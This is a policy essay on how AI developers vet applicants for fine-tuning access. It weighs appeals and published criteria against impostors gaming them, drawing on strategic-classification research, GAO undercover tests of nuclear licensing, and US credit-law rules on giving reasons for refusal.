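*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that research institutions vouch for individual users of biological AI tools. The company hosting a tool would choose which institutions to trust. Independent researchers could ask an institution to sponsor them, but refusals would count as a further sign of risk. A human would have to review a case before the company suspended or revoked access, which protects people who already have access more than it protects researchers who cannot find a sponsor.

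### The case for these rights

An appeal can correct a mistake that a new application would repeat, such as the director's false match with a sanctions list. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a biomedical researcher complains that safeguards were still interfering with ordinary academic work a year after an earlier episode. The post is one user's account and concerns blocked requests, not fine-tuning.

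A mistaken decision also does more harm when other companies act on it. Feldman and colleagues want hosting companies to share lists of people and institutions that have lost access for misuse, so that those listed cannot simply move to another platform. If ten companies used the same list, one wrongful entry could shut a researcher out of all ten. A company that shares its decisions therefore has more reason to allow an appeal than one that keeps them in-house.

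Published criteria could help small and unknown applicants, who have no account manager to ask. Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy often favour well-resourced, established institutions over newer ones, particularly those in the Global South. Publication alone doesn't remove that bias. If a developer requires an email address from a recognised institution, an independent consultant fails whether or not the rule is public. But if it is public, the consultant can avoid a pointless application or argue for a different kind of proof, which the developer could accept on appeal.

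Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had an advantage because they had read the government's framework, while most open-source developers had been left out of the preview. Unwritten rules for fine-tuning could likewise favour large customers with account teams.

Developers may also favour applicants who suit their commercial interests. Harrington and Vermeulen worry that control over research access lets developers prefer work that matches their priorities or threatens them less. OpenAI has acknowledged that the group it chose to test GPT-4 before release was biased towards English-speaking academics in the United States, Canada and Britain. This bias does not prove commercial favouritism, and OpenAI later recruited more widely.

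The conflict could be greater for fine-tuning. If the developer sells its own software for reading contracts, refusing the contract company would weaken a competitor, and the developer could describe the refusal as a matter of risk. A statement of reasons would offer little protection, since the developer would write it. An independent reviewer who could compare the application with others would offer more, as would published totals. If the totals showed that the developer refused 60 percent of applicants that competed with it and 10 percent of similar applicants that did not, it would need to explain the difference, even if each refusal letter looked reasonable.

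Staff may decide more carefully if they have to record what was wrong with an application and know that somebody else may check their decision. Longpre and colleagues suspect that companies devote few resources to research applications, which makes careless decisions and long silences more likely. But a developer can satisfy a loosely worded duty to give reasons with a standard paragraph, much like OpenAI's list of common causes of failed verification. To change how staff decide, the duty would have to require them to name the criterion the applicant failed and, where safe, the fact that led them to that conclusion.

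### Objections

Information that helps honest applicants can also help impostors. Longpre and colleagues argue that their legal safe harbour gives attackers no new permission, because it protects only researchers who can show afterwards that they followed the rules. That argument works less well for fine-tuning, because the developer must decide whether to grant access before it sees how the customer behaves. De Mooy draws a more useful comparison with US export controls. The government has long published the technical thresholds that trigger them, such as the key length of encryption software, but kept its assessment methods secret. A developer could likewise publish that it requires a year-old business registration without revealing how it spots a forged one. Criteria and assessment methods are harder to separate when the developer refuses an applicant because the purpose looks risky.

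Appeals also take staff time. Carter and Butchello found that small teams may struggle to maintain even simple checks, and that more complex ones need extra resources and continuing support. Frontier developers have more money, but they still need someone who understands a laboratory's work to review its purpose carefully. If half of the 214 applicants refused under the strict line in the earlier example appealed, and each case took three hours, one person would need about eight working weeks to review them. That seems manageable for a product sold to businesses. A large company can also handle far more appeals when the cases are simple, as Anthropic does with account bans.

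Longpre and colleagues would let universities approve researchers, which would shift much of the work to the universities. They note that a company could still choose only a few partners or exclude its critics. The proposal also does little for commercial applicants without a university's backing. For them, a developer could begin by hearing appeals over facts, such as a mistaken identity match, which take less time than disputes over risk.

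Written reasons could expose a developer to lawsuits. A refused firm might argue that the developer had ignored its own criteria or treated a competitor better, and use the letter as evidence. The developer's lawyers may prefer to refuse without explanation. But giving no reasons carries legal risk too. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers, warns that unclear or unfair access tiers could invite legal action. An internal appeal would let the developer correct a bad decision before the applicant hires a lawyer. It would also encourage the developer to keep its reasons short, accurate and tied to the criteria, which would make them more useful to the applicant.

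Delay is a stronger objection. *Asymmetry by Design* acknowledges that even ordinary tiered access involves administration that could slow legitimate defenders. If the same staff handle appeals and first applications, every long appeal keeps other applicants waiting. A guaranteed response time helps only if the developer provides enough staff to meet it, and it must be short because the model may be withdrawn. An applicant for GPT-5 fine-tuning that appealed on 5 December 2026 and waited nine weeks would win on the day Microsoft withdrew the model. A quick review limited to new evidence and obvious mistakes would be more useful than a thorough one that came too late.

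The most fundamental objection is that a private company may choose its customers. Feldman and colleagues defend revoking access to biological AI tools from users who break the rules, calling access "a privilege, not a right". A developer might say the same about fine-tuning, especially since it could share the blame if a customer misused the model. But a duty to explain and review decisions would not force the developer to approve anyone. Harrington and Vermeulen describe an earlier proposal in which an independent board would recommend research projects and the developer would keep the power to approve, reject or defer them.

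The developer's freedom to refuse is also easier to defend when its decision affects only its own service. If developers share an exclusion list, one company's decision restricts the applicant's access across the industry. A developer also has a better case for refusing without giving reasons or offering an appeal when the applicant has a good substitute. The contract company could probably tune an open-weight model instead, but a researcher studying the safety of one closed model could not, because the research would then be about a different model.

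### Promises, contracts and legal duties

Longpre and colleagues ask for voluntary promises. Companies can adopt these quickly and try them out, but they can also ignore them. In 2023 several developers promised the White House that outside experts would help test their models before release. Harrington and Vermeulen report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta then released models without giving Britain's AI Safety Institute prior access, though Google and Anthropic later let it run some tests. The main penalty for breaking such a promise is criticism, which depends on outsiders noticing. Outsiders can easily check a promise to answer within two weeks, but would find a promise of "fair consideration" almost impossible to check.

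A developer could make the promise binding by putting it in the terms applicants accept when they apply. If the terms guaranteed a decision within 14 days, with reasons, an applicant who got neither might have a claim for breach of contract. The claim would often be worth little, because the applicant would have to show what it lost because the decision was late or unexplained, and a court would be unlikely to order the developer to tune a model as compensation. The developer also writes the terms and can usually drop the promise for future applicants.

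A developer that promises published criteria, reasons or appeals may undo much of that promise by reserving "sole discretion" in the same document. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic used this wording in their safe harbours for security researchers to keep the final decision on whether a researcher had acted in good faith. As Longpre and colleagues point out, this left the companies a clear way to deter honest research. A researcher could follow the written rules and still lose the protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research*, a policy brief on seven companies, lists "not sole discretion" among the protections it compares.

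The clause may change less than it seems to for somebody applying to fine-tune a model, because a company is generally free to refuse a contract to a stranger anyway. It matters more to applicants who already have an account agreement and to approved customers who could lose access. Suppose the terms promise a decision in 14 days with reasons, but leave approval to the developer's sole discretion. A firm refused on day 30 without explanation could complain about the delay and the missing reasons, but ordinarily not about the refusal itself. Other clauses might limit even those complaints, for instance by calling the 14 days a target.

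A developer whose terms give it sole discretion over access may still face legal limits. Courts in many places expect a party to use contractual discretion honestly, and some also forbid arbitrary decisions, although the result depends on the contract's wording and governing law. Laws against discrimination and anti-competitive conduct may apply whatever the terms say. But these limits are hard to enforce without evidence of why the developer refused. If it refused an applicant to protect its own product, a message reading "not approved" would give the applicant almost nothing to take to a lawyer. An enforceable right to reasons could therefore be useful even where the developer keeps full control over the outcome.

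A legal duty would be harder for the developer to escape. Harrington and Vermeulen suggest a law modelled on Article 40(4) of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms. A platform may object only if it does not have the data, or if access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information. Under a similar rule for fine-tuning, an approved university team would have a right to access unless the developer showed a specific danger. The rule would also need a regulator. The Federation of American Scientists has also asked Congress to promote independent AI safety research, so both proposals are again about researchers.

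Lawmakers could give commercial applicants a right to see the criteria, receive reasons for a refusal and have it reviewed, without giving them a right to approval. A developer could not remove these rights by changing its terms. A regulator could also examine many refusals together and find a pattern of favouritism that no single applicant could see.

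## Publishing access criteria when some applicants are impostors

Published criteria help honest applicants send the right evidence or avoid a pointless application, but they also help impostors. If a developer announces that it wants a research purpose that fits the applicant's mission, an impostor can invent a mission and a matching purpose. Whether publication does more good than harm depends largely on how hard it is to fake what the developer asks for.

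### When an applicant will alter the evidence

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification, which means sorting people who can change the information used to sort them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game. A decision-maker publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Each person may then alter their features, at some expense or effort, before the decision-maker applies the rule. The decision-maker wants to accept those who deserved it before they altered anything. For example, a school might select pupils by the number of books in their homes, because that number predicts success. Parents who learn this can buy books to get their children admitted, even if nobody reads them.

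In the model acceptance is worth +1 and rejection −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance gains 2. Write c(x, y) for the cost of changing one's features from x to y. A person whom the rule would reject at x moves to the cheapest acceptable y if

c(x, y) < 2

and otherwise stays put. Put in money, an applicant alters a feature when the gain from approval exceeds the cost of altering it. If fine-tuning access is worth $50,000 to an impostor and a convincing false company costs $8,000, the impostor will pay for the company.

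A decision-maker who expects this can raise the pass mark. Suppose a developer scores applicants out of 100 and wants to approve those who deserve at least 50. It knows that applicants will find it worthwhile to add up to 20 points, so it sets the pass mark at 70. Applicants who start at 50 or above can reach the mark, while an impostor who starts at 45 can reach only 65. The rule sorts everyone correctly, but an honest applicant at 55 must add 15 points to pass. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, measure this side effect as the "social burden", the average cost that qualified people would have to bear to be sure of approval.

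Raising the threshold for approval works in this example because every applicant gains the same amount from approval. An impostor who values access ten times as highly as a small firm does will do much more to reach the threshold, so the developer can't set it high enough to stop the impostor without also excluding the firm.

### How hiding a rule can increase its errors

The obvious alternative is to keep the rule secret. Hardt and colleagues doubt that this is a robust solution, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the results, though they accept that some decisions may need secrecy. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied what happens when a firm hides its rule and applicants guess it from what happened to other people. They define the price of opacity as

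error rate with the rule hidden − error rate with the rule published.

The firm uses the same rule in both cases, although it designed the rule for applicants who know the pass mark. In the scoring example, an honest applicant who scores 55 might guess that the pass mark is 60, improve to 60 and fail. Another might guess 80, decide that they can't reach it and not try.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that hiding the rule must increase total errors if it changes the outcome for a share of people more than twice the published rule's error rate. Suppose the published rule is wrong for 3 percent of people and hiding it changes the outcome for 8 percent. At most 3 of those 8 points can be corrections, since the published rule was wrong for only 3 percent, so at least 5 must be new mistakes. Below the threshold, hiding the rule can increase or reduce errors, and it reduced them in some of the team's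 experiments.

The team also ran a simulation on 20,222 loan records from the lending site Prosper, using six features that a borrower could change, such as the number of credit inquiries. Hiding the rule added about 9 percentage points of error when borrowers had seen few other people's results, and still added about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. One simulated borrower would have qualified without changing anything, but nearly all of that borrower's contacts had been refused, so the borrower guessed wrong, altered the application and lost the loan. The researchers computed borrowers' responses rather than observing them, so the percentages depend on the assumption that people respond rationally to what they have seen.

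Another result in the paper matters more for vetting. When the firm hides its rule, everyone whose outcome changes goes from approved to refused. A person who can meet the real standard will do so if they know it, and a person who can't will not meet it by guessing. For a given rule, secrecy therefore never lets in an impostor whom publication would have kept out. It produces more refusals of honest applicants, and possibly of impostors. The price of opacity counts refusing an honest applicant and approving an impostor as equal errors, so a developer that would rather refuse fifty honest applicants than approve one impostor can accept the theorem and still hide its rule.

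Secrecy does worse when applicants rely on old rules. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) considers a decision-maker that keeps revising its rule while applicants can see only earlier versions. In the worst case, the number of mistakes it makes grows by a factor that depends on how long applicants remember old rules or on how many kinds of applicant can make themselves look alike. The proof assumes that some rule would sort everyone correctly and that the decision-maker does not randomise. A developer that changes its criteria without updating its help page, leaving applicants to rely on old forum posts, would be in a similar position.

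Waizmann (2025), in *AI in Action*, finds that a firm whose algorithm learns from strategic consumers earns more in the long run if it hides the algorithm's inputs from them. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020), by contrast, identifies a broad set of conditions under which a firm gains by publishing its algorithm. Both papers concern firms and their ordinary customers, so they are a weak guide for a developer worried about a few dangerous applicants.

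A developer could also publish part of its rule. Hikri and Rosenfeld give the example of an employer who announces that a coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, without saying which. Candidates who are good at both can pass either test, while the others must prepare for both or risk failing. Their analysis suggests that a moderate amount of ambiguity can produce fewer errors than full disclosure or full secrecy. A developer might similarly list three documents and say that it will verify one of them. But Hikri and Rosenfeld assume that people prepare for the worst case. An impostor who loses little by failing may fake just one document and hope it is the one the developer checks.

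### When secrecy prevents gaming

Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that officials and companies exaggerate the danger of people gaming published rules. Disclosure does harm only if the criterion is a loose proxy for what the decision-maker cares about, applicants can change it with effort or expense that the likely benefit justifies, and the disclosure adds to what they already know. Applicants who have to enter a registration number on a form, for example, already know that registration counts. Some applicants also respond to a criterion by becoming more deserving, such as a laboratory that appoints a biosafety officer because the developer asks for one.

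When applicants know only part of the rule, they have to discount the gain by the chance that their effort will work. If p is the chance that faking succeeds, G the value of access and c the cost, faking is worthwhile when

p × G > c.

Suppose access is worth $50,000 to an impostor, and a fake has a 10 percent chance of succeeding if the criteria are secret and a 50 percent chance if they are public. The expected gain, before the cost of the fake, is $5,000 under secrecy and $25,000 under publication. A false statement of purpose that costs $200 to write is worth trying either way, so secrecy only makes it fail more often. A false company that costs $8,000 to set up is worth creating only if the criteria are public. Evidence that costs $60,000 to fake is not worth faking in either case. Secrecy therefore protects the developer most when the criterion is cheap or moderately expensive to fake,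 and hardly at all when it is very expensive.

Cofone and Strandburg write mainly about automated systems that combine many features, often drawn from databases the applicant does not control. To game such a system, an applicant would have to change several features together without knowing how much each one counts, so they think a decision-maker can often list the features if it keeps the weights secret. They treat falsified data as a minor threat because decision-makers can rely on verified or third-party sources. Vetting for AI access, however, usually starts with a form and a few documents that the applicant supplies. Falsified data is then the main threat, unless the developer verifies what applicants submit, as Cofone and Strandburg assume decision-makers will.

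They also warn that decision-makers may cite the risk of gaming to avoid scrutiny of careless or biased decisions. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) makes the same point about gaming and trade secrets. A developer with a real concern should be able to explain what an impostor would do with knowledge of each criterion. It is hard to see how an impostor could use the knowledge that a rule excludes everyone without an account manager.

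Security engineers often go further and say that a sound system should not need secrecy at all. The idea comes from the nineteenth-century Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who held that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By that standard, a vetting process is poor if it fails once impostors read the criteria.

Human vetting fits Kerckhoffs's principle poorly, though. A key is a small secret that its owner can replace after a leak, and cryptographers can attack their own cipher as often as they like to find its weaknesses. A reviewer who judges whether a stated purpose sounds sincere has no equivalent of a key, so if impostors learn what sounds sincere, the developer cannot simply replace the leaked secret. Confirming a credential with its issuer comes closer to the principle, because knowing that the developer checks a professional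 register does not get an impostor listed on it.

Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, contrasts the engineers' maxim with the military one that loose lips sink ships, and asks when each is right. According to Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), one factor in Swire's model is how much an attacker learns from each attack, and secrecy helps a great deal in surveillance, where the people being watched would change their behaviour if they knew. A reviewer looking for suspicious details in an application is doing something similar. The warning signs stop working once applicants know them. (What impostors can learn from their own refusals is a separate problem.)

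### Criteria ranked by the cost of faking them

Undercover tests of a different licensing system show how much the choice of criterion matters. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses companies to hold radioactive materials. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, incorporated two companies that existed only on paper and applied for licences to buy machines containing radioactive sources. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007) reports that they found everything they needed for the NRC application on the NRC's website, except training for a radiation safety officer. An examiner phoned to explain what was missing. The investigators then faxed a promise to return the machines to the company's office between jobs, although the company had no office. The NRC licence arrived about four weeks after they applied.

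They sent a nearly identical application to a state that ran its own licensing, and withdrew it when the examiners said they would visit. The public information was much the same in both cases, but setting up a convincing site would have been much harder than faxing a promise.

The NRC later directed officials to visit unknown applicants. For a second GAO report titled *Nuclear Security* (2016), investigators leased vacant premises for three fictitious companies and did nothing to make the sites look occupied. Officials who asked hard questions stopped two of the applications. In the third case, the official accepted the investigators' assurances, and the company got its licence. A check designed to be hard to defeat can become easy to defeat if the person carrying it out does not look closely.

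In the most recent test, the investigators forged licences instead of applying for them, using images that they had found on the internet, according to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. They sent the forgeries to companies that sell radioactive material. Two sellers accepted them, but a third order failed because someone recognised the licence as fraudulent. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) recommended that sellers confirm such licences with the regulator, which the rules did not require for that quantity of material. The NRC drafted a rule, but GAO reported in 2025 that the commissioners had been unable to reach a decision on it in March 2024. GAO was still asking for better protection against forged licences in 2026.

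These tests involved a government regulator and physical goods, but an AI developer asks applicants for many of the same things. The criteria below are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to fake.

| Criterion | What faking it takes | What an impostor gains from publication |
|---|---|---|
| Written purpose | An hour or so of writing | Almost everything needed to pass |
| Business registration | A fee, plus a wait if the company must have a minimum age | Time to prepare a company |
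| Professional accreditation, on a document the applicant sends | An edited certificate | The name of the certificate to forge |
| Public record of work | Months of real work, or a fabricated record that survives a search | A target to work towards |
| Accreditation that the developer confirms with the issuer | Passing the issuer's own assessment, or posing as a firm that has passed | Very little |

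Accreditation appears twice because the difficulty of faking it depends on how the developer checks it. A certificate sent by email is no harder to forge than the NRC's paper licence was.

Anthropic seems to recognise this in its instructions for the Cyber Verification Program, which does not cover fine-tuning. It prefers links it can check independently, such as a public registry, a certification directory or the issuer's own page. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. An established testing firm that applies for Red Team Access can offer an accreditation or full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. Outside bodies decide who gets either, so listing them does little to help impostors.

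The same firm can instead offer a recent vulnerability credit, which is a public record of work and hard to fake, but a skilled criminal group could earn one. Cofone and Strandburg point out that a signal is informative only if it is less burdensome for people who have the quality in question than for people who lack it. A vulnerability credit distinguishes skilled applicants from unskilled ones but is much weaker evidence of what they intend to do.

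The four items that smaller firms must supply instead differ in how hard they are to fake. An impostor can easily arrange a year-old registration and a public description of services. A redacted contract or test report is easy to invent because the redactions remove the details that a reviewer could check. A client reference is better if Anthropic contacts the client. The requirement for two testers with certificates in offensive security provides most of the protection, but an impostor could use the names of real certificate holders, so Anthropic needs to confirm that they work for the firm.

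The criteria for in-house teams also vary in how easy they are to fake. A team can show that its organisation has a currently certified security programme, or that it has for at least 12 months run a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Both are expensive to fake. The team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance, which a dishonest applicant can falsely claim at no cost.

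OpenAI relies more on written statements in its biology programme, which does not cover fine-tuning either. It treats a false or misleading answer as a material breach of contract. That may deter a university, but a company created for the application has little to lose. The requirement for a verifiable affiliation therefore has to be the main safeguard against impostors.

Security testing is unusual in having so many accreditors. Nobody accredits companies to read contracts, so the contract company would need other evidence. It could name customers for the developer to call, or point to several years of ordinary account use, which the developer can check in its own records. The developer can also examine the training data. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam in a Brazilian social network and observed that a spammer can't remove a link to malicious software without making the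 message useless. The same may be true of training data, since an impostor who removes everything harmful has less to gain from the training, although some will try to disguise the harmful material.

### Honest applicants without expensive credentials

Criteria that are hard for impostors to fake can also be hard for honest applicants to meet. Anthropic lets individuals apply only for its lowest tier, so an independent researcher who does offensive testing cannot get Red Team Access, however strong their evidence. A new firm may have excellent staff but no accreditation, and its first clients may forbid it from sharing their contracts.

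Requiring a costly accreditation can exclude honest applicants while admitting impostors. Suppose the accreditation costs $20,000 and fine-tuning access is worth $15,000 to an honest two-person firm. The firm will not apply, but an impostor who values access at $50,000 will pay for the accreditation if the issuer asks for little beyond the fee. A developer therefore needs to know what an issuer checks before relying on its accreditation.

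Hiding the criteria also puts outsiders at a disadvantage. In the Prosper simulation, among creditworthy borrowers who had seen few other people's results, the hidden rule refused roughly half of those whom the published rule would have approved. Borrowers with more information did better. Applicants for AI access who know a developer's staff or other customers can likewise find out what the developer wants, while newcomers have to guess.

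A developer can publish a second route for applicants who do not belong to an institution, in which its own staff do more of the checking. A technical reviewer might interview an independent researcher about past projects and call someone who supervised one of those projects. The developer could then approve a small fine-tuning job before a large one. Interviews take staff time and a skilled impostor might pass, but independent researchers would at least have a way to apply.

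### The balance for 1,000 applicants

The case for publishing access criteria depends partly on which criterion the developer uses. Suppose that, in the earlier pool of 980 honest applicants and 20 impostors, a developer with secret criteria refuses 15 percent of the honest applicants, many of them because they sent the wrong evidence. Suppose also that publishing the criteria cuts this to 5 percent. The effect on impostors depends on whether the developer relies on an applicant's written statement of purpose or on an accreditation that it confirms with the issuer.

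| Criterion | Honest applicants refused | Impostors approved |
|---|---|---|
| Written purpose, secret | 147 | 6 |
| Written purpose, published | 49 | 18 |
| Issuer-checked accreditation, secret | 147 | 1 |
| Issuer-checked accreditation, published | 49 | 2 |

Publishing the criterion prevents 98 false refusals in both cases. It adds 12 false approvals if the criterion is a written purpose and 1 if it is the accreditation. If we count all errors equally, as Ghalme and colleagues do, the developer should publish either way, because total errors fall from 153 to 67 with the written purpose and from 148 to 51 with the accreditation.

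Few developers would count false approvals and false refusals equally. Publishing the written-purpose criterion stops being worthwhile once a false approval does more than about 8 times as much harm as a false refusal (98 divided by 12). For the accreditation criterion, the threshold is 98 times. If a false refusal costs an honest applicant $5,000, these thresholds equal about $41,000 of harm per average false approval for the written-purpose criterion and $490,000 for the accreditation. The harm from spam might stay below both figures, but the harm from serious help with a biological weapon would far exceed them.

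Two of the assumptions favour publication. One is that all 98 applicants gain access. If 38 of them instead stayed away after reading the criteria and seeing that they would fail, the developer would record nearly the same improvement in its refusal rate, but only 60 more honest applicants would be approved. The break-even figures would drop to 5 for the written-purpose criterion and 60 for the accreditation criterion. The other assumption is that impostors are rare. With 200 impostors among the 1,000 applicants and the same percentages, publishing the written-purpose criterion would prevent 80 false refusals and add 120 false approvals, which would not be worthwhile even for a developer that considers the two errors equally serious. Publishing the accreditation criterion would add only 10 false approvals, and would still be worthwhile if a false approval did up to 8 times the harm of a false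 refusal.

Changing the criterion can reduce errors more than keeping it secret. With only 20 impostors, replacing a secret written-purpose criterion with a published accreditation requirement cuts false refusals from 147 to 49 and false approvals from 6 to 2. This comparison favors accreditation, because many honest applicants may not be accredited. If the requirement excluded 300 of them, the developer would refuse 153 more honest applicants than under the secret criterion to stop 4 more impostors, or about 38 per impostor. It would then have to decide whether one impostor could do enough harm to justify those refusals, or pay for interviews that would let some of the 300 in.

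## Reasons for refusal under credit and data-protection law

A developer can refuse a firm that meets all of the developer's published conditions, and the firm then needs a statement of reasons to find out why. Since the 1970s, Congress has required US lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. The requirement does not cover fine-tuning, which is a service, not a loan, but practice under it has produced detailed rules on what counts as a reason. European data-protection law also includes a right to have some automated decisions explained.

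### A credit refusal step by step

Under section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. An application is complete once the lender has all the information it normally considers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the regulation, explains how lenders should apply it in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*.

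US law requires an adverse-action notice when a lender refuses credit or a consumer report counts against someone. A lender that refuses credit must either give its reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that she can have them if she asks within 60 days. If her application lacks something she could supply, the lender may ask for it or refuse the application as incomplete. But if the lender had enough information to decide and refused her on other grounds, it cannot give the missing information as its reason.

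The bank must give the specific, principal reasons for its refusal. *reg b adverse action*, a discussion on a website for bank compliance staff, quotes two explanations that the regulation rules out: that the refusal followed the lender's "internal standards or policies", and that the applicant did not reach a qualifying score. Both are true of almost any refusal, so they give the woman nothing to check. If the bank cites her length of employment, she can check the dates it has on file.

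The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must be the factors the bank actually considered, such as the age of the car, even if the applicant would not see why they matter. But the bank doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short or how long would have been enough.

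Many lenders calculate a score first and then have a person review some applications. If an applicant fails at one stage, the lender must give reasons from that stage. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, leads to automatic refusal, the lender must name it. A developer that followed these rules would have to tell an applicant that the identity check had failed, or that a reviewer had doubts about the training data. A standard list of common causes, like OpenAI's, would not be enough.

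The CFPB also describes how a lender can identify the principal reasons for a refusal from a score. One way is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed and find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. A developer could do the same for fine-tuning applications. In this hypothetical example, the developer scores each of four factors out of 20 and requires a total of 60.

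| Factor | Average for firms that just passed | Refused firm | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading history | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| Control of training data | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Customer references | 16 | 13 | 3 |
| Stated purpose | 14 | 16 | None |
| Total | 63 | 40 | 23 |

The principal reasons are trading history and control of training data. If the developer named only trading history, the larger shortfall, the firm could raise that score to the full 20 and still fail with a total of 54.

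Regulation B does not give the woman a right to appeal, so the bank doesn't have to reconsider its decision. Once she knows the reasons for the refusal, she can correct a mistake and reapply, go to another bank, or complain to a regulator if she suspects discrimination.

### Lighter rules for businesses

Most fine-tuning customers are businesses, and lenders have fewer duties to businesses than to individual applicants. BankersOnline's *denying large commercial applicant* quotes the rule for businesses with revenue above $1 million in the previous financial year. The lender must tell the business its decision within a reasonable time, but can do so by telephone. It must give written reasons only if the business asks for them in writing within 60 days, and the quoted rule does not require the lender to say that the business can ask.

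According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action Notice Requirements for Business Credit Applicants*, a lender must notify smaller businesses of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application, though again it can do so orally. The CFPB includes people applying for credit to start a business in this group. A lender that does not want to sort applicants by revenue may follow the rules for smaller businesses with every business applicant.

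If the contract company from the earlier examples had revenue of $5 million and wanted a loan, it would fall under the lighter rule. A similar rule for fine-tuning would take developers little work, because they would write statements only for applicants who wanted them. In the earlier example, the developer refused 214 firms under the strict line. If a third of them asked for a statement, the developer would have to write about 71. But firms that did not know they could ask would get nothing, and these are likely to be newcomers without an account manager. A sentence in the refusal email telling applicants they can ask would fix this with almost no extra work.

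### Mistakes in an outside report

A specific reason is of little use to an applicant if it is based on wrong information, such as another person's unpaid debts. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers information that a lender gets from outside. A lender that refuses a person because of a consumer report must name the agency that supplied it and tell the person that they have 60 days to request a free copy from the agency and can dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete. The agency normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute, and must correct or delete information it finds to be wrong or cannot verify.

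These duties are in addition to those in Regulation B. As the CFPB points out, a lender that only discloses its use of a credit report has not given a reason for the refusal. If the lender refused because the report showed late payments, it must say so in the notice. Listing the main factors behind the applicant's credit score isn't enough either.

The dispute goes to the agency, which can correct its records but cannot approve the loan, so the applicant still has to reapply. For the director with the false sanctions match, disputing the record first would be much better than just reapplying, because the match would be gone when the developer checked again. Other companies that used the same agency would also get the corrected record.

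An AI customer may be able to use this law, depending on what the outside company checks. The law protects individuals, so a report about a company's registration or finances does not count. A consumer report must also contain information bearing on matters such as a person's creditworthiness, character or reputation, and it must come from a business that assembles such information for others to use in certain decisions about that person. A contractor that only compares a passport with a selfie is probably not producing a consumer report. A search for criminal convictions, fraud or links to sanctioned people is much more likely to produce one. Identity-checking companies often say in their contracts that they are not consumer reporting agencies, but a court would look at what they do.

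Courts have applied the US Fair Credit Reporting Act to sanctions matches. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez after the credit agency TransUnion reported a possible match with a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other sanctioned people. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 people whose alerts TransUnion had sent to businesses could seek damages for its failure to use reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy.

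The Ramirez case is only a partial guide because Ramirez wanted a car for personal use and the alert came with a credit report. The director has a weaker claim because the company applied for fine-tuning, so a developer could argue that it took no adverse action against an individual. An independent researcher who applied in their own name would have a better claim, especially if the developer had bought a background report. Even then, a court might find that the law does not cover an application made for business purposes.

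A developer could voluntarily follow the useful part of the law by naming the outside company whose information led to the refusal and choosing contractors that let people correct their records.

### US rules in late 2026

In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued two circulars on lenders that use algorithms. CFPB (2022) said that lenders must give specific reasons even if they rely on complex models, and that a lender could not excuse a vague notice by saying it did not understand its own software. The second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), covered the checklists of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms. Lenders using AI could not tick the nearest item if the true reason was something else.

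The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It said it would now issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back enforcement. It did not rule out reissuing some of the guidance, but Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both circulars as withdrawn in April 2026. The bureau also withdrew a 2021 opinion against matching people by name alone, the practice that had affected Ramirez.

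The circulars interpreted existing duties, which remain. Regulation B still requires specific reasons, and the commentary requires lenders to give the factors they actually used. NCLC (2026), a consumer-law group, told members of Congress in August that consumer protection law applies whether or not a company uses AI. An applicant can also sue a lender over a bad notice, but a federal regulator is less likely to take up the complaint.

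The CFPB changed other parts of Regulation B in 2026. According to Consumer Reports' *The Consumer Finance AI Standard*, federal regulators enforcing the credit-discrimination law can no longer rely on disparate impact as of 21 July. Under that doctrine, a lender could be liable for a practice that fell more heavily on a protected group, even unintentionally. Applicants who suspect discrimination now depend more on evidence of why the lender refused them, such as the notice. CFPB (2026) also narrowed a rule on collecting data about small-business loan applications and set a compliance date of 1 January 2028. Neither change abolished the duty to give reasons.

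In November a dispute began over a framework that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published to help its examiners assess how banks use AI. OCC (2026) calls the technology "super intelligence", following a recent executive order, and lists credit decisions among the uses covered. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the framework does not address models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. The group also wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026).

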